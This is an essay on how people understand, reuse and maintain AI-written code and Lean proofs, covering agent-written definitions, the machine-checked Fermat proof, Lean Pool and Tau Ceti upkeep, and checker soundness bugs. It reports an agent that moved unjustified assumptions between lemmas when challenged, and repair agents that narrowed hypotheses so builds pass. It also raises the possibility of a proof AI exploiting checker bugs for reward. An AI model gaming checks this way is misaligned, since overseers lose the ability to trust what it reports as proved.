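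Copilot can explain code, but these students didn't have to ask it for explanations. In other experiments, the few people who did ask had mixed results. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two developers who questioned the assistant about its finished code had the highest scores. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the six agent users who asked for an explanation of the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, against 65% for those who pasted in the task's requirements. These groups are too small to show whether explanations help. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would give developers unfamiliar AI-written code, offer explanations to a random half, and then have everyone make a change without AI.

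An AI can describe what code does, but the code may not show why it does it, as with the delivery surcharge, and better models won't remove that limit. If the reason exists only in somebody's memory, a plausible explanation may be worse than none. Storey warns that AI-written documentation can make a team appear to understand the code and make its cognitive debt harder to detect.

*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype for building guided paths through a system that connect users' needs, design decisions, code, tests and open questions. AI suggests stops on the tour and flags ones that may be out of date, while people decide what matters, check the connections and write the story. Storey demonstrates the prototype on its own code.

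Teams under pressure may not take the time to learn the code. One practitioner quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when people can't understand the code behind a bug, they give the bug to an AI, let it make the fix and rerun the old tests. According to the paper, this works around the team's lack of understanding without fixing it, and makes the team more dependent on AI.

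## Can mathematicians reuse and revise machine-written proofs?

Mathematicians can cite a machine-checked theorem as soon as they trust its statement. The definitions and smaller results behind it are much harder to reuse, because AI systems tend to build only what the current proof needs. People have reworked some AI-found mathematics very quickly, mostly when it came with a short formula or a readable argument.

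### Why a checked proof may be hard to build on

Lean code for mathematics consists of definitions, theorem statements and proofs. Definitions matter most for later work because everything else refers to them. If two people define the same object separately, a theorem about one version doesn't apply to the other until someone proves that the versions match and carries the theorem across. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, warn that this can be harder than starting from scratch. (A "sorry" is the placeholder that marks a missing proof in Lean.)

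A theorem's statement determines how widely people can apply it. Ilin and Nugent saw an AI agent set out to prove x = y but instead prove only "if x = 0 then y = 0", because its current proof needed nothing more. Both statements are true, but the weaker one gives no information about y when x is 5.

The text of a proof matters less because later theorems rely only on the statement. An ugly proof does little harm until someone wants to generalise the theorem, reuse a step from the proof or repair it after a software update.

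In a well-designed library, even the definitions can be replaced. Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of fractions that close in on a value, but as Asher and Pellegrino point out in *Lean Census* (2026), all but a few files use the real numbers only through basic properties, such as the rules of arithmetic. Someone could therefore change the construction without changing most of the library.

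### One good definition out of 62

Ilin and Nugent had Claude Code write a Lean proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result about sheaves. A sheaf attaches data, such as continuous functions, to each open region of a space so that matching pieces on overlapping regions fit together. Cohomology groups measure, roughly, what can go wrong in extending local data to the whole space. The theorem says that on a suitable space of dimension d, every cohomology group numbered above d is zero.

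The researchers wrote the statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so the agent could not make the theorem trivial by redefining its terms. They also gave it a textbook proof to follow. After nine active days, Lean accepted the result, which was about 5,000 lines long. One of the two researchers, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the code as a possible library contribution. Claude and Codex agents worked through the expert's requests for about two weeks, and the same expert reviewed the code again:

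| Part of the code | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| File organisation | Confusing names and layout | Fixed |
| Theorem statements | Mostly too narrow to reuse | All requested changes made, but the agents found few others themselves |
| Interface | Proofs kept unfolding definitions instead of using general results about them | Later files were cleaner, but the interface itself was bloated |
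| Proofs | Long and hard to read | Better, but uneven |
| Definitions | Dozens of narrow and often unnecessary ones | No noticeable improvement |

The expert judged that the agent got one of its 62 definitions right. That definition describes how a closed set sits inside a larger space. Mathlib already had the equivalent for open sets, and the agent probably copied the pattern.

The agent's definition of a finitely generated subsheaf is more typical. A finitely generated subsheaf is a part of a sheaf that you can build from a finite list of starting elements. In the same way, you can make every even number, and nothing else, by adding and subtracting 6s and 10s.

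The agent defined the concept only for data that can be added and subtracted, on an ordinary topological space, because the proof needed nothing more. The concept also makes sense for data that can be multiplied as well, and in settings more general than a topological space. A mathematician who needs one of those versions has to write a new definition and new proofs of its basic properties. A human designer would have defined the general version first and derived the agent's version as a special case.

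Other definitions gave a new name to something Mathlib already had. One only saved a single character of typing. Another had a long name that mentioned cohomology and two other concepts, all unrelated to it. Such duplicates add clutter and can also interfere with Lean's automation, some of which works by matching the text of a statement. If a goal uses the new name, the automation may fail to find a theorem that uses the old one.

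The agents did best when they could easily tell that a task was finished. For example, they could search for remaining uses of an old name, or check that a theorem still compiled after they removed an unnecessary assumption. They completed these tasks even when doing so required a large refactor. They did worse when asked to build an interface for cohomology, which Mathlib had defined but not yet developed. Whenever a later proof needed a fact about cohomology, they added another lemma (a small supporting theorem), and the file grew to almost 800 lines. A good designer would have looked for a few general results that also covered future needs.

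Joseph Myers, who helps build Mathlib, anticipated this problem in *Discussion*, a 2025 thread that Kevin Buzzard began on the Lean community's chat site. Myers said that an AI might write 1,000 proofs using awkward definitions and then tidy every one without complaining that the same inconvenience kept coming up. A person would take the repeated inconvenience as a sign that the definitions were wrong. Myers compared the shared understanding behind Mathlib's design to Naur's idea of a program as a theory.

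Ilin and Nugent's study covers one theorem and relies on one expert, who was also an author and knew which version was which. The expert judged how reusable the code looked, and nobody tried to prove a new theorem with it. Some criticisms, such as that of two near-identical definitions under different names, hardly depend on taste, but another reviewer might have accepted more than one of the 62.

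Ilin and Nugent also say that a surplus of narrow lemmas could still suit a large repository that agents search. People, however, need a small set of results they can find and remember.

### How AI-written libraries differ from reviewed ones

Asher and Pellegrino looked for similar patterns across whole libraries, using statistics instead of an expert. They compared four AI-written libraries, including the enormous Tau Ceti, with Mathlib and two smaller libraries in which people review every contribution. They also measured Mathlib's archive, a separate collection of one-off proofs:

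| Measure | Three reviewed libraries | Four AI-written libraries | Mathlib's archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | 0.89 |
| Theorems with at least one inline claim | 10–21% | 25–49% | 31% |
| Private declarations | 1–4% | 14–37% | 3.3% |
| Type-class instances | 5.4–10.7% | 0.8–3.2% | 6.4% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23–31% | 44–54% | 19% |

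An inline claim is a fact that an author proves within a longer proof. Suppose a proof about prime numbers needs the fact that the product of two odd numbers is odd. If the author proves it inline instead of as a separate lemma, later proofs can't cite it, and the next person who needs it has to prove it again. Separate lemmas also helped the agents in Ilin and Nugent's study. When a proof took Lean too long to check, splitting it into named lemmas worked better than raising the time limit.

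A declaration is a named item, such as a theorem or definition, and other files can't use it if its author has marked it private. Marking declarations private can be reasonable, because hiding internal details is part of good interface design. But if up to 37% of a library is private, people can't reuse much of its work without first editing the original files.

A type-class instance records that an object belongs to a general family. For example, an instance recording that polynomials form a ring (a system with addition and multiplication) lets Lean apply Mathlib's theorems about rings to polynomials automatically. With fewer instances, users have to make more of these connections themselves. They also have to supply each explicit argument by hand every time they apply a theorem.

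The archive helps to separate the effect of who wrote a proof from the effect of why they wrote it. People wrote and reviewed the archive's proofs, but these contain about as many inline claims as proofs in the least extreme AI-written libraries. Inline claims may therefore be common wherever authors want to prove one particular result and don't plan to build on it. Purpose doesn't explain the other differences as well, because the archive resembles Mathlib in its use of private declarations, instances and explicit arguments.

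Age might explain some of the gap, since people have been refactoring Mathlib for years and the AI-written libraries are new. Subject also matters, because the rate of inline claims varies seventeenfold between Mathlib's own areas. But even within theoretical computer science, the reviewed library, CSLib, has 0.31 inline claims per theorem and 4.1% private declarations, while the AI-written CSLib Frontier has 1.61 and 18.7%. Those two libraries also differ in size and aim.

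The comparison is also partly between reviewed and unreviewed code. Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if an AI drafted some of it. A careful reviewer might well have told the AI systems to make fewer declarations private. The researchers also calculated several dozen statistics and reported the ones that best illustrated the differences, so the libraries may be more alike overall than they appear in the table.

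Nobody has yet checked whether these statistics match what reviewers and maintainers mean by quality. Asher and Pellegrino suggest testing whether code moves towards Mathlib's values as people prepare it for Mathlib. Until someone does that, we won't know whether the statistics are more informative than the code metrics that predicted so little about human understanding. The private declarations are the most convincing evidence because they stop other files from using a result, whatever reviewers think of them.

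### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

In August 2026, Claude agents produced the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents worked largely on their own for eleven days. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

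The result has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 lemmas local to individual proof files, and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed the proof, and one also confirmed that it proves the right statement.

Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. But Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, told Anthropic that AI-written formalisations are "now robust enough to be built upon".

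These two judgements are compatible because they concern different kinds of reuse. The agents used the Prove2Me platform, which gave each theorem its own entry and checked each proof using only the statements of the theorems it relied on. An agent could therefore use another agent's theorem without reading its proof. The platform also kept a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could search for results. Agents built on each other's theorems thousands of times, and the finished proof shows that these theorems fit together.

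Inside the proofs, though, the agents shared much less. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what might keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude reported that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files exactly match a statement in another proof file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files, so the proof has high repetition viscosity, meaning that a single change may have to be repeated in many places.

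The theorems are also narrower than their names suggest. Wiles's argument depends on major results by other mathematicians, including Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, and the agents proved each result only in the cases they needed. According to the project's documentation, none of these should be cited as a formalisation of the general theorem. Some properties of elliptic curves (the curves at the centre of the argument) apply to one chosen equation for the curve, although the same curve can have many. A number theorist working on a different problem may therefore find that the theorem they need is missing or doesn't fit.

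Claude's assessment is an AI's account of its own project, but the code is public, so anyone can check the number of duplicates. The assessment also suggests that better proving ability had not solved the problem Ilin and Nugent saw a few months earlier. The agents again proved little beyond what they needed, this time in a far larger proof.

People can read the code, but they won't learn much from it about why it works. The project published it without comments, because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. The lack of comments hardly affects mathematicians who want to understand the argument for Fermat's Last Theorem, because they can read the human literature that the agents followed. It would matter much more for a theorem with no other written proof.

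Claude suggested that Mathlib's contributors could still use the code as a worked example, with people writing new, general versions of the parts that Mathlib lacks. Mathlib's review process would limit even that. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard as saying that Mathlib doesn't currently accept AI reviews, that its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of it has been poor, and that about 3,000 pull requests are already open.

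It was easier for the agents to reuse human-written code than for mathematicians to reuse the agents' code. The agents adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier human project. Buzzard's team writes its code for people to read and reuse, and moves the general parts into Mathlib as it goes.

### How people reworked a counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture shows how quickly people can sometimes take over an AI's result. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volumes. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points that are close enough together to the same place. The conjecture, open since 1939, was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, and that another polynomial map reverses it.

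In July 2026, the AI model Fable found a map from (x, y, z) to (u, v, w) that breaks this rule:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A mathematician can check both facts in minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz published a check in Isabelle, another proof assistant, within about a day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 20 July 2026).

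The formula is easy to verify but hard to edit, because it gives no hint of why it works or which numbers someone could change. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, rebuilt it from a simple operation, using a geometric explanation that others had already found. The main steps are:

1. Multiply a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic polynomial. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them could be L, with the other two making up Q. So three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic.
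2. Require that L and Q share no root, and fix their relative scale. A small change to L and Q can't then swap L's root with one of Q's, so two pairs that are close together never give the same cubic.
3. Keep only the pairs whose product lies in a carefully chosen three-dimensional set of cubics. With the right choice, a polynomial change of variables turns these pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space.

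In the new variables, the multiplication becomes Fable's formula, apart from trivial changes. Tao calls the last step a miracle and says he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations, so his work was not purely direct editing.

Other mathematicians changed the result itself. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) lists an infinite family of counterexamples that Gallagher found the day after the announcement and a geometric explanation that Speyer gave three days later. Gao then constructed counterexamples in every dimension above two. An easy way to reach higher dimensions is to add variables that the map leaves unchanged, but Gao shows that his explicit higher-dimensional examples are not just such maps written in another form. In September, Arno van den Essen,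 who wrote a book on the conjecture in 2000, published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

### Simpler proofs in computer science

Theoretical computer scientists have done similar work on longer arguments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of simple conditions. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes slightly less than exponential time. By November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted what they call an elementary refutation. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites it alongside the two AI papers.

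To repair earlier work, some researchers needed to know only what the AI systems had proved, not how. Hundreds of published theorems had assumed that ETH was true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to replace ETH with a weaker assumption from 1990, which the new algorithms are too slow to refute. The usual method for proving that other problems are hard still works with the weaker assumption.

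Others had to examine how the proofs work. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, first uses the new algorithms as they stand to show that ordinary computers can simulate a theoretical "guessing" computer faster than expected, then uses a stronger fact from the proof to get a further result. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lowers the point at which Anthropic's algorithm would start to beat older ones, but estimates that no algorithm of the same general type would help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. It adds that the refutation disproves another hypothesis, which neither AI paper had noted.

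In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) report faster algorithms for two standard problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers had widely assumed that the time needed must grow roughly as n² for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and the new algorithms lower both exponents. The paper appeared in October 2026, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) simplified its argument the same month.

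### Why these results were easier to rework

All these reworkings started from a formula or a written argument that an expert could follow. The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines, and the computer science results were written up as papers. People could leave out routine steps, try a different order and see where they might prove a stronger claim. The Fermat code includes all the routine steps and has no comments, so it is a much worse starting point than the papers it formalises.

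The people involved also knew the subject very well. Van den Essen, for example, had studied the Jacobian conjecture for decades. Such experts have something close to what Naur meant by a theory, even when they didn't find the result themselves. They may still need time to understand a new proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that extends his own 2016 paper. He presumes it is correct because there is reportedly a Lean version, but says it will take him a while to digest.

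A problem's fame also helped attract people to work on its proof. Experts gathered to examine OpenAI's 2026 result on the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes one of them, Thomas Bloom, on the human role in "discussing, digesting, and improving this proof". Few mathematicians would spend a week doing that for one of the Fermat project's 533,000 supporting lemmas. The successful cases are a biased sample because people rework the results they find most interesting and seldom write about the ones they ignore.

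Lean may also reduce the pressure to produce a readable argument. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way that explains it. If they never write it up, other mathematicians will be able to rely on the theorem but will have little help in changing it.

An AI's working notes may contain some of the explanation missing from its proofs. In the thread with Myers, Tao argued that people learn from failed attempts at a proof, and that some of this insight shapes how they write the final version. Machine-made proofs can be correct and still lack it. Eric Vergo, another participant, replied that an AI's attempts and error messages are text that people could save and study. Tao agreed that the records of his own experiments with AlphaEvolve, an AI system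 that searches for mathematical constructions, had been valuable and in some ways more interesting than the final results.

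## Who keeps machine-written proofs working when their software changes?

AI agents now do most of this maintenance in the archives built for AI-written proofs, while people still maintain Mathlib. In the archive with the most detailed record, agents and maintainers got the whole collection compiling again after each of six upgrades. But some of the repairs changed what theorems assume, and nobody logged how much human help the agents needed.

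### Why a finished proof stops compiling

A Lean proof is mostly a list of commands, called tactics, that tell Lean how to build the proof. These commands rely on names, definitions and automation in Lean and Mathlib, which both keep changing.

An update to Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, can stop a proof from compiling even though the theorem is still true. Suppose a proof uses the tactic `simp`, which simplifies a goal with the rules Mathlib has marked for it. `simp` leaves an expression containing gcd(n, n), the greatest common divisor of n and itself, and the next line replaces gcd(n, n) with n. A later version of Mathlib adds that rule to `simp`. Now `simp` makes the replacement itself, so the next line fails because there is no gcd(n, n) left to replace.

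Mathlib has a tool that warns authors about this pattern. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), who work on the library, describe it and several other tools in *Growing Mathlib*. They say most adjustments are much simpler and consist of renaming a theorem or a file. When someone renames a theorem, Mathlib keeps the old name for several months with a warning that gives the new one.

### What upkeep costs people

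In 2025, Mathlib had 1.9 million lines of code and about 30 maintainers, most of whom also had teaching or administrative jobs. People who change one part of the library have to deal with the effects on every other part, but people with separate projects built on Mathlib have to keep those projects up to date themselves.

The largest job was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which are different languages. A program translated what it could, and volunteers then spent ten months porting about a million lines, roughly a dozen files a day. They left more than 5,000 notes where a faithful translation had not worked. About 1,500 remained in 2025.

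Detailed costs are available for seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware, unrelated to Lean's kernel). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof in the Isabelle proof assistant that seL4's code meets its specification. The code had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the tools the team built for it. The team also reported what it cost to repair the proof when they changed the system:

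| Change to seL4 | Cost of repairing the proof |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisations | Low, and roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new system call that runs a short series of existing ones | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions for replying to a message | About 1 person-year |

The last change touched less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much work as the original proof. It broke facts about permissions that the proof relied on throughout the system, so the team had to prove many of them again. Green and Blackwell would call this knock-on viscosity.

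Most of Mathlib's upkeep repairs the text of proofs without changing the mathematics. The seL4 changes that took the most work altered the program that the proof was about, so the team needed new arguments as well as new text. So far, AI-written archives have mainly needed repairs like Mathlib's.

### What would go wrong with a badly written library?

In *sloplib*, a thread on the Lean community's chat site, Buzzard (2026) asked on 4 February why people shouldn't let AI fill a copy of Mathlib with bad proofs. His Fermat project needed many facts about elliptic curves, and progress was slow. AI might supply them in proofs ten times too long, with awkward definitions that nobody would want to maintain. AI would then maintain them, and Buzzard asked people to assume there was enough money to keep the AI running. He asked how such a library would collapse, "if it collapses at all".

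Anne Baanen replied that it would soon need many powerful machines, because Mathlib already kept ten busy and the AI's files would be huge. Buzzard thought money might solve that. Bryan Wang pointed out that even with money for the AI, the library might outgrow an ordinary mathematician's computer. Only people with access to large machines could then inspect it, let alone edit it.

Joseph Myers suspected that the excess length would compound. If each proof is ten times too long, each theorem uses ten times as many lemmas as it needs, and the library contains ten slightly different versions of each larger piece, then the library is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times too long. Each further level like these would multiply the length by ten again. Myers had no measurements, but Markus de Medeiros described something similar in a project to move a library from another proof assistant to Lean. One person's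 AI-written version was about ten times as long as the original. Its early stages looked tolerable, but the later ones, which depended on them, were worse.

Shreyas Srinivas expected so many variants of the same definition that users would spend their time working out which ones fit together. He had also tried to have an agent formalise a famous theorem about distributed computing, giving it instructions but writing no code himself. The definitions went well, but then the agent began adding unreasonably strong assumptions to the lemmas. When he objected, it moved the assumptions to other lemmas or changed the definitions. He gave up after about three hours.

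In the main reply, Alex Kontorovich proposed a series of agents to clean up the proofs. One would shorten them, another would improve their structure and a third would rewrite the result in Mathlib's style. He argued that if the agents did this well, the library need be no worse than Mathlib. He also passed on Christian Szegedy's argument that mathematicians often get a definition wrong at first, run into trouble when they use it and then fix it, and that AI could do the same.

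Srinivas answered that formalisations are brittle even if mathematics is robust. Szegedy's argument also depends on somebody reacting to the trouble, and Myers had already doubted that an AI would. A definition that nobody builds on may never cause any trouble.

Terence Tao gave an example of many unreadable proofs being useful. The Equational Theories Project settled 22 million questions about which of some 4,000 algebraic laws imply which others. It formalised about 600,000 of the answers in Lean and deduced the rest from them. Automated tools produced nearly all the proofs, and few offered any insight. But people chose the laws and designed the collection, so the project avoided the hardest part of Buzzard's proposal, letting AI write the definitions.

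Some objections would apply even if the AI's code were good. Filippo Nuccio feared that people would stop learning how to build a formal library, and that the community would find it very hard to recover that shared knowledge. Patrick Massot said mathematicians do this work for the pleasure of understanding something together, so he saw no reason to hand it to AI.

### Delete, freeze or repair

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had already designed a library along these lines, called merely-true, but had not launched it. Under its rules, which *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* reproduces, automatic checks would replace human review. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the managers would save a copy of the old library, update it and delete every file that no longer compiled. They hoped that agents would repair the deleted files and put them back.

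Floris van Doorn liked the deletion rule. He expected most AI-written files to fail at every update, and thought the files that still worked would show how to write sturdier proofs. The deleted files could be used to test repair tools. The blog post favored keeping each broken theorem's statement and marking its proof as missing, because deletion could regularly remove large parts of the library. That seems better for anyone building on the library, since other files could keep using the statement while someone repaired the proof.

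Another option is to leave the proof on the old version of Mathlib. Ralf Stephan asked in the thread whether a proof becomes invalid just because Mathlib has changed. It doesn't, but it is hard to combine with work that uses a newer version. Palomar, a registry that Morrison launched in August 2026, takes this approach and leaves updates to authors.

| Project | What happens when an update breaks a proof | What people do |
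|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Contributors and maintainers repair it | Take responsibility for the code and review it |
| merely-true (proposed) | The managers delete the file, and agents may restore it | Approve accounts |
| Palomar | The checked version stays as it is, and the author may submit an update | Submit and update their own projects |
| Lean Pool | Agents repair it | Oversee the merges |
| Tau Ceti | AI workers repair it before the update takes effect | Write the plans and the review rules |

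### Lean Pool's repair record

Lean Pool collects finished formalisations, whether people or AI wrote them, and keeps them all on one version of Lean and Mathlib. By late November 2026, its front page, *lean-pool*, listed 406 projects totalling 14.9 million lines.

The maintenance figures come from *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026), which covers an earlier stage of the archive, up to 21 September, when it had 211 projects and 3.2 million lines. Vasily Ilin co-founded the archive, and AI produced almost all of the paper apart from one page. For each upgrade, the paper counts the projects that failed to compile before anyone repaired them. "Rc" marks a release candidate, a trial version of Lean.

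| Upgrade to Lean version | Projects tested | Projects that failed | Lines changed in the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 (75%) | 25,583 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 (64%) | 5,653 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 (70%) | 11,690 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 (13%) | 5,221 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 (2%) | 4,676 |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 (51%) | 5,951 |

At least half of the projects broke in four of the six upgrades, so van Doorn's expectation was roughly right for the larger upgrades and too pessimistic for the smaller ones. The merely-true rule would have deleted files from most projects several times in one year, though many projects would have lost only part of their code. Because the counts combine human-written and AI-written projects, they don't show whether AI-written proofs break more often.

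In the last upgrade, agents and maintainers added or removed 5,951 lines, about 0.2% of the archive. The necessary repairs were smaller still, because that count includes tidying in projects that had compiled without trouble.

That upgrade also has the fullest record. An automatic process tried all 191 projects on the new version, found 97 failures and gave each one to a repair agent. Ninety-five repair jobs succeeded, and the two that failed were on projects about Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the fundamental groups of graphs. A successful job could still leave errors that appeared only when the projects were combined. Further agent-assisted work fixed the remaining errors, including those in the two failed projects, and the combined archive passed its checks.

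Some of the repairs strengthened the hypotheses of supporting results, which made those results easier to prove but narrower. For example, a lemma that once applied to every function might now apply only to measurable ones, which are regular enough to integrate. Lean accepts either version, and Ilin acknowledges that a successful build does not show that every statement still means what it did before the upgrade.

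Those changes may have been necessary, since Mathlib's results sometimes gain hypotheses too. But they resemble what Srinivas's agent did when it got stuck. Somebody has to compare the old and new statements to catch an unnecessary change. Lean Pool's tools summarise changed statements for reviewers, but the summary is only advisory. The archive also had an AI service that reviewed the mathematics of submissions, but the maintainers had switched it off by 21 September. When the service had reviewed the same pull request more than once, its verdicts matched in only 37 of 69 pairs of reviews, although the code had sometimes changed in between.

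Ilin has no record of the human labour or money the upgrades took, so the paper shows that agents can do most of the repairs, but not that they do them more cheaply than people.

### Did the predicted costs appear?

Compile time has not risen sharply so far. On the same machine in September, Lean Pool took 60 minutes to build and Mathlib took 37, or about 19 and 16 minutes per million lines. Lean Pool used nearly three times as much memory. Lean Pool's rules help keep build time down by forbidding the option that lets a slow proof run past Lean's usual time limit.

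The per-line comparison doesn't address Myers's worry about how many lines there would be. Most Lean Pool projects are also independent of each other, so excess length has fewer levels at which to compound. The drawback of that independence is duplication, since two projects can define the same concept differently.

The cleaning agents have made modest progress. The largest clean-up that Ilin measured removed 54,965 lines and cut the build time by 5.8%. Another removed 12,515 lines but made the build 5.4% slower, because a shorter proof can make Lean search more. These clean-ups mainly shortened and sped up proofs. Finding better abstractions, which Kontorovich's other agents would do, is harder.

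### Tau Ceti's division of work

Tau Ceti, launched in July 2026, comes closer to Buzzard's idea because it is a single connected library that AI writes, but it is meant to avoid being "badly written". People write the roadmaps, which set out what mathematics to formalise and in what order, and they write the rubrics that AI reviewers apply. AIs write, review and repair the code. People can report problems, but an AI fixes them.

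The project follows Mathlib much more closely than Lean Pool does. Every hour, a program looks for the newest version of Mathlib that has built successfully. It opens one update and keeps the target version fixed while AI workers repair whatever broke, saving unfinished repairs between sessions. The update takes effect only after passing the full checks and a review, and then the program picks a new target. Frequent updates mean fewer changes to deal with at a time. But a repair to a shared definition can affect everything built on it, whereas a fault in one Lean Pool project usually stays in that project.

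The review rubrics require the AI to look for statements that are trivially true, definitions that don't match the intended mathematics, and repairs that only move a problem elsewhere. The last of these would include shifting an assumption from one lemma to another. The project has built a system that runs these reviews automatically on every pull request but has switched it off for now, so contributors start the reviews by hand.

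Tau Ceti also adopts a version of Szegedy's argument. Its founders consider AI-written definitions untrustworthy at first, and expect people to trust the library's definitions only after others have proved more theorems with them and connected them to other parts of mathematics. A separate question, which also arises for ordinary software, is whether controlling the roadmaps and rubrics gives people enough control over the library.

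### Why old proofs need rechecking

An update to Lean can also fix a fault in Lean itself, in which case the old version may have accepted something false. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, presents an invalid proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 accepts. The proof is short enough to fit in a screenshot.

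The trick depends on a command called `native_decide`. Lean's kernel normally checks a calculation by working through the definitions. With this command, Lean instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the result. The two methods gave different results for a function that extracts part of a text string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the definition gives an empty string, but the machine code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

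Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days of the report, and version 4.34.0-rc1 includes the fix. But anyone who had relied on a proof that an older version wrongly accepted because of the fault would find out only by running it again on a corrected version.

A quicker test in this case is to check the proof's axioms, which Lean can list for any theorem, because a proof that uses `native_decide` depends on an extra one. Lean Pool allows only the three standard axioms, so its rules would have excluded the false proof. The Fermat proof that Claude wrote in August also uses only those three, so this bug doesn't cast doubt on it.

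Bugs in the kernel are more serious because a list of axioms may not reveal them. *Lean FRO's Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note from the non-profit that develops Lean, describes one fixed on 28 July that could let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. The bug even got past Comparator, a tool that exports a proof and checks it again separately. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not have this bug. But *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, that passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda by exploiting a different bug in each.

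Someone built that proof to exploit bugs in the checkers, and a proof written in good faith is unlikely to hit two such bugs. An AI that is rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof might still learn to exploit one. AI is also helping people find these bugs. Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to do so, and *Lean FRO's Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding another kernel bug, which was fixed six days before the Collatz bug. As people find and fix more bugs, they have more occasions to recheck old proofs.

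### Were the large AI-written proofs rechecked?

Some proofs have been rechecked as a side effect of upkeep. When Lean Pool moves to a new version of Lean and rebuilds from scratch, the new kernel checks every proof again. Two large projects with both human and AI authors, one on the closest vector problem (135,818 lines) and one on error-correcting codes (112,078 lines), were previously on Lean 4.32.0, which predates both July kernel fixes. Both now compile on 4.34.0. So does the archive's largest AI-written project in September, a 641,073-line proof about the equations of fluid flow. Once the repairs were done, rebuilding the entire archive took an hour on a machine with 16 processors. Rebuilding catches proofs that exploited a bug since fixed in Lean, but a second, independent checker would give better protection against undiscovered bugs.

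The Fermat proof needed a special recheck before its release. The Prove2Me platform had marked the theorem as proved at about 10 p.m. on 17 August, but had checked it only piece by piece. Anthropic describes how Claude's agents planned to test the whole:

1. Download all of the roughly 30,000 pieces and compile them again outside the platform.
2. Check that each proof establishes the statement recorded for it, using only the three standard axioms and the other pieces it declares.
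3. Check that the pieces never depend on each other in a circle. If theorem A relies on B and B relies on A, each can pass separately although neither has been proved.
4. Run the proofs through the kernel again.

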